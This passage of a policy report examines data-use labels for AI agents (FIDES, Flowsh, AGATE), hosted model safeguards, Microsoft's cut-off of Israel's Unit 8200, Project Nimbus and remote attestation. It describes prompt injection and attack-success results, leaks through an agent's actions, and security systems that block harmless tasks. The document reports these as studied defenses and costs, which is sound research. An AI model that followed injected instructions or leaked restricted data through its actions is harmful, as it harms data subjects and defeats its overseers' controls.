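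Labels spread further when agents had to relay messages through one another. In teams of five with four sensitive steps out of 20, routing messages through a central coordinator raised the affected share by about five percentage points over an ideal layout. Across nine layouts, losses almost always fell as the proportion of agents that could communicate directly rose (a rank correlation of −0.96). Concentrating the sensitive tools in a few agents also helped. But even the ideal layout lost some usefulness, and Gregory and colleagues conclude that systems need declassification as well as good design. They did not run a language model, so the percentages may not apply to real agents.

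Another remedy is to let an agent handle data without reading it. FIDES, a system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, gives the agent a placeholder for a restricted record, and the agent can pass that placeholder to an authorized tool. If the agent needs a fact from the record, a separate model with no tools reads it and replies in a fixed form, such as yes or no. The originator can allow wider use of such an answer because it reveals little. The originator would also have to limit the number of questions, because 20 yes-or-no answers can identify one address among a million.

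Language models make label creep worse, because nobody can yet trace precisely which inputs shaped an answer. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), the output must currently take the labels of all the inputs. In the earlier example of the five-record summary, the tax record's label would cover every sentence, including the one about criminal convictions.

Costa and colleagues point to a method that identifies the inputs that influenced an answer and regenerates the answer from only those inputs. The sentence about convictions depends only on the court record, so the method could remove any restrictions it inherited from other records. Unfortunately, it could do the same for the sentence about night shifts, because the pay record alone supports that sentence, even though the analyst requested the pay record only after seeing the tax record.

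### Retyping what the screen shows

Data loses its label when a person reads it on a screen and types it into another system. Nazir and colleagues cite a federal investigation of BayCare, a US health system. Someone opened a patient's electronic record using the credentials of a medical practice that had legitimate access. A stranger later contacted the patient with photographs of her printed records and a video of the electronic one. A sticky policy would probably have released the decryption key, since the credentials were valid.

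Technical controls can make bulk copying much harder, even though they cannot stop a determined employee from copying one person's address. A clerk retyping one address a minute would need almost 20 working weeks to copy the 47,289 addresses that the IRS gave ICE. Photographing the screen is faster, but someone still has to open each record, and the log shows which account opened it.

An AI agent's copying is easier to control than a person's, because the agent can act only through software. In *Kairos* (2026), whatever an agent writes inherits the labels of everything it has read. The agent cannot remove a label by saving text to a file and opening it in a new session.

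An agent's actions can still reveal what it has read. If it opens a deportation case only for people whose restricted record shows an expired visa, anyone who sees the list of cases learns what those records contained. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that FIDES does not stop such leaks, and argue that stopping them would make the system too restrictive to use.

### What labels cost an AI agent

Most of this research aims to stop prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that an agent will read. FIDES stopped every such attack in a standard set of tests. With its security checks switched off, FIDES completed 6.3% fewer tasks than a basic agent because of its extra machinery.

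*Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) extends labels to the command line, where agents do much of their work. The system records which files and websites each command uses, and stores labels with the files so that the labels last between sessions. The researchers tested it with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol and compared it with a setup that allowed almost everything.

| Measure | Almost no restrictions | Flowsh |
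|---|---|---|
| Office tasks completed, with an approver | 96.1% | 88.2% |
| Approval requests per completed office task | 6.7 | 1.2 |
| Command-line tasks completed, with an approver | 77.5% | 67.8% |
| Office tasks completed, with no approver | 94.1% | 58.8% |
| Successful attacks, with no approver | 51 of 51 | 0 of 40 |

Flowsh also took 17% to 34% longer and used 17% to 55% more tokens, the units of text that users of a model pay for.

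Without an approver, Flowsh completed all 24 runs of office tasks that did not mix untrusted material with confidential data, but only 6 of the 27 runs that did. With an approver, it completed 21 of those 27. Police analysts often need to mix the two kinds of information, for instance when they compare a tip from the public with confidential files.

Enforcing use restrictions would probably have greater drawbacks than these tests showed, for two reasons. The approver in the tests never made a mistake, whereas Kim and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that people accept about 93% of its coding agent's permission requests and pay less attention as the number of requests grows. The tests also let confidential data leave if nothing untrusted had influenced the agent, on the assumption that the user wanted to send it. That exception makes sense when defending against hackers, but it would let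 a deputy deliberately send a restricted record to ICE. Kim and colleagues say users can remove the exception, though this would probably lead to more approval requests and fewer completed tasks.

Other systems also block legitimate work. *AGATE* (2026) reports denials in six of eleven harmless file-processing scenarios. It also lists content that changes form as a limitation.

These systems work best inside one organization. Flowsh stores its labels in the computer's file system and relies on other programs on that computer not to change them. A labeled file emailed to a second agency would normally arrive without its label. To keep the label, both agencies would need compatible software and an agreement on what each label means, much as US intelligence agencies share one system of markings.

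### Keeping the data or model at home

An originator avoids many of these problems by never handing over the object. *Data Station* (2023) applies this idea to data by letting owners specify who may run which program on which dataset and require their own consent before the system releases any result. A health agency could use such a system to let fraud investigators check for duplicate payments without showing them patients' addresses.

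For AI models, the equivalent is hosted deployment, in which the model runs on servers the supplier controls and the customer only sends requests. The supplier can screen requests and answers with classifiers, keep logs and cut off an account. It can also tighten a safeguard for every customer at once, which Meta cannot do for copies of Llama that people have already downloaded.

OpenAI says that in its classified work for the Pentagon, it runs its own classifiers, provides cleared staff and supplies no models without safety training. It says this arrangement lets it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines, which cover surveillance, autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores.

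"Cloud-only" does not specify who controls the servers. Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department* noted that OpenAI was not yet on Amazon's cloud, which the government uses. If another company or the government runs the servers, OpenAI may control the safeguards while someone else decides who can access the servers and what information can leave them.

### What a supplier can see on a classified network

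A classifier on a classified network can screen every request, but the company's managers generally cannot read those requests. Cleared employees may see a troubling request and be forbidden to describe it to colleagues without clearance. OpenAI has not publicly explained what its cleared staff may report, or to whom. OpenAI probably still sees more than Anthropic does with Claude Gov.

A supplier that sees a request may not be able to tell its purpose. "Summarize these 200 messages" looks the same whether the messages came from a foreign spy or an American protester, unless their text makes it clear. The supplier would need to know who wrote the messages and how the agency obtained them. Classifiers are better at catching requests that are suspicious in themselves, such as one to build a dossier on a named American.

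If a safeguard blocks a lawful request, the user gets no answer, whatever the contract permits. The contract matters afterward, when the department asks OpenAI to change the safeguard. The published terms permit use for all lawful purposes "consistent with" operational requirements and safety and oversight protocols. OpenAI could cite the protocols and argue that it gave permission to use the system but did not promise that the system would do everything asked of it. The department could cite its operational requirements. OpenAI's reading seems slightly stronger, particularly if the full contract gives it the "full discretion" over safeguards that it claims.

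Bargaining power may matter more than either reading. Tillipman reports that Altman told employees he hoped OpenAI's models would be good enough that the government would accept them "even if our safety stack annoys them". Altman also expected at least one competitor, presumably xAI, to offer to do whatever the government wanted.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Microsoft's dealings with Israel's Ministry of Defense show how much a cloud supplier can learn without reading its customer's data. The ministry was an ordinary commercial customer, bound by terms that prohibit mass surveillance of civilians. In May 2025, after employees protested, Microsoft's *Statement on the issues relating to technology services in Israel and Gaza* (2025) reported that internal and external reviews had found no breach of its terms. The reviewers had interviewed dozens of employees and examined documents. Microsoft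 also said it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers, or what the ministry did on other companies' clouds.

On August 6 The Guardian reported that Unit 8200, Israel's military surveillance agency, was keeping recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. According to eWeek's *Microsoft Restricts Israel Defense Ministry’s Azure Access After Surveillance Report*, the unit had collected millions of everyday calls from Gaza and the West Bank, stored them in a closed-off part of Azure and analyzed the audio with AI. Microsoft hired a law firm to investigate, with technical help from a consultant.

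On September 25, 50 days after the article appeared, Microsoft disabled some of the ministry's subscriptions, including cloud storage and AI services. Brad Smith, the company's president, explained the decision to employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (2025). Investigators had examined Microsoft's own financial records, documents and messages, but had not opened any of the ministry's content, because Microsoft promises its customers privacy. They found evidence that supported parts of the article, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services.

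Smith thanked The Guardian, whose sources had information that Microsoft "could not access". The earlier review had found nothing, probably because it is hard to learn much from storage bills without knowing what the storage holds. Investigators knew which records to check only after the newspaper made specific allegations. A supplier that keeps its privacy promises may therefore depend on whistleblowers to enforce its terms. But if a cloud company read its customers' files, hospitals and law firms would have good reason to avoid it.

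The cut-off was more precise than ending a contract, because Microsoft disabled only particular services and said its cybersecurity work for Israel would continue. But the cut-off came too late to separate the unit from its data. According to Lawfare, Israeli military officials told local media that the unit had expected the move and backed up the data beforehand. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved the recordings out of the Netherlands in early August and, according to intelligence sources, planned to put them on Amazon's cloud. Amazon did not respond to the Guardian's request for comment.

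A hosted model would have been harder for the unit to move than recordings. The unit could copy its own files to another cloud, but a customer that loses access to a hosted model has no weights to copy. The customer still keeps every transcript and translation the model has already produced, and it can look for another supplier.

### Project Nimbus

Google and Amazon had reportedly agreed not to do what Microsoft did. Under Project Nimbus, a 2021 contract with an initial term of seven years, they provide cloud services to Israeli government bodies, including security services and military units. Pearls and Irritations' *‘No restrictions’ and a secret ‘wink’* reports that leaked Israeli Finance Ministry documents show the contract forbids the companies to restrict how Israel uses their products, even when a use breaches their terms of service. The Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's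 summary of the Guardian investigation says the companies also may not suspend or withdraw Israel's access.

Google, however, told The Intercept (2024) that Nimbus was for ministries that "agree to comply with" its terms of service and acceptable use policy. Both accounts could be accurate if the ministries accepted Google's terms but Google gave up the power to cut off service when they were broken, which would leave it with no practical way to enforce them. If Unit 8200 did move its recordings to Amazon, and if the Nimbus terms cover them, Amazon could not disable the service as Microsoft did.

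Israel also wanted to know if anyone else obtained its data. If a court in another country orders Google or Amazon to hand over Israeli data and keep the order secret, the company must reportedly alert Israel with a payment based on that country's dialing code. The Wire gives the amounts as 1,000 shekels for the United States (+1) and 3,900 for Italy (+39), due within 24 hours of the transfer. Both companies deny evading any legal obligations.

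Israel had an understandable reason to limit the companies' power, since a government that moves its records to foreign companies' servers could lose them through a boycott, a court order or a change of management. American military planners had the same worry about Anthropic. A narrower term could have protected essential services while letting the companies disable a specific prohibited use, perhaps after notice and an independent ruling.

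### What remote attestation can prove

Remote attestation lets a computer prove to a remote party which software it is running. A security chip or processor computes a short code from the software as it loads and signs the code with a secret key built into the hardware. The remote party checks the signature and compares the code with the one it expects. Even a slight change to the software produces a different code.

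Requiring a computer to prove what software it is running could strengthen both sticky policies and suppliers' classifiers. A trust authority could release the key to data under a sticky policy only after a computer proved that it was running an approved viewer. A supplier could send a customer an encrypted model and release its key only to a machine running the supplier's classifier. On a classified network, the machine could report that the approved classifier was running without revealing any requests, which might satisfy both the agency and the supplier. The Pentagon might still object, because the supplier could disable the model by withholding the key.

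Attestation depends on the security of the hardware. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix demonstrated TEE.fail, an attack that extracted attestation keys from servers using equipment costing less than $1,000. The attack required physical access to the machine, which customers have when they run a model in their own data center. Attestation also shows only that approved software is running, not that the software is free of flaws.

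Attestation can support a purpose limit only where someone has turned the purpose into a rule that software can check. It could prove, for example, that a machine releases only yes-or-no answers or refuses any search without a case number, but it could not detect a user's false reason for a search.
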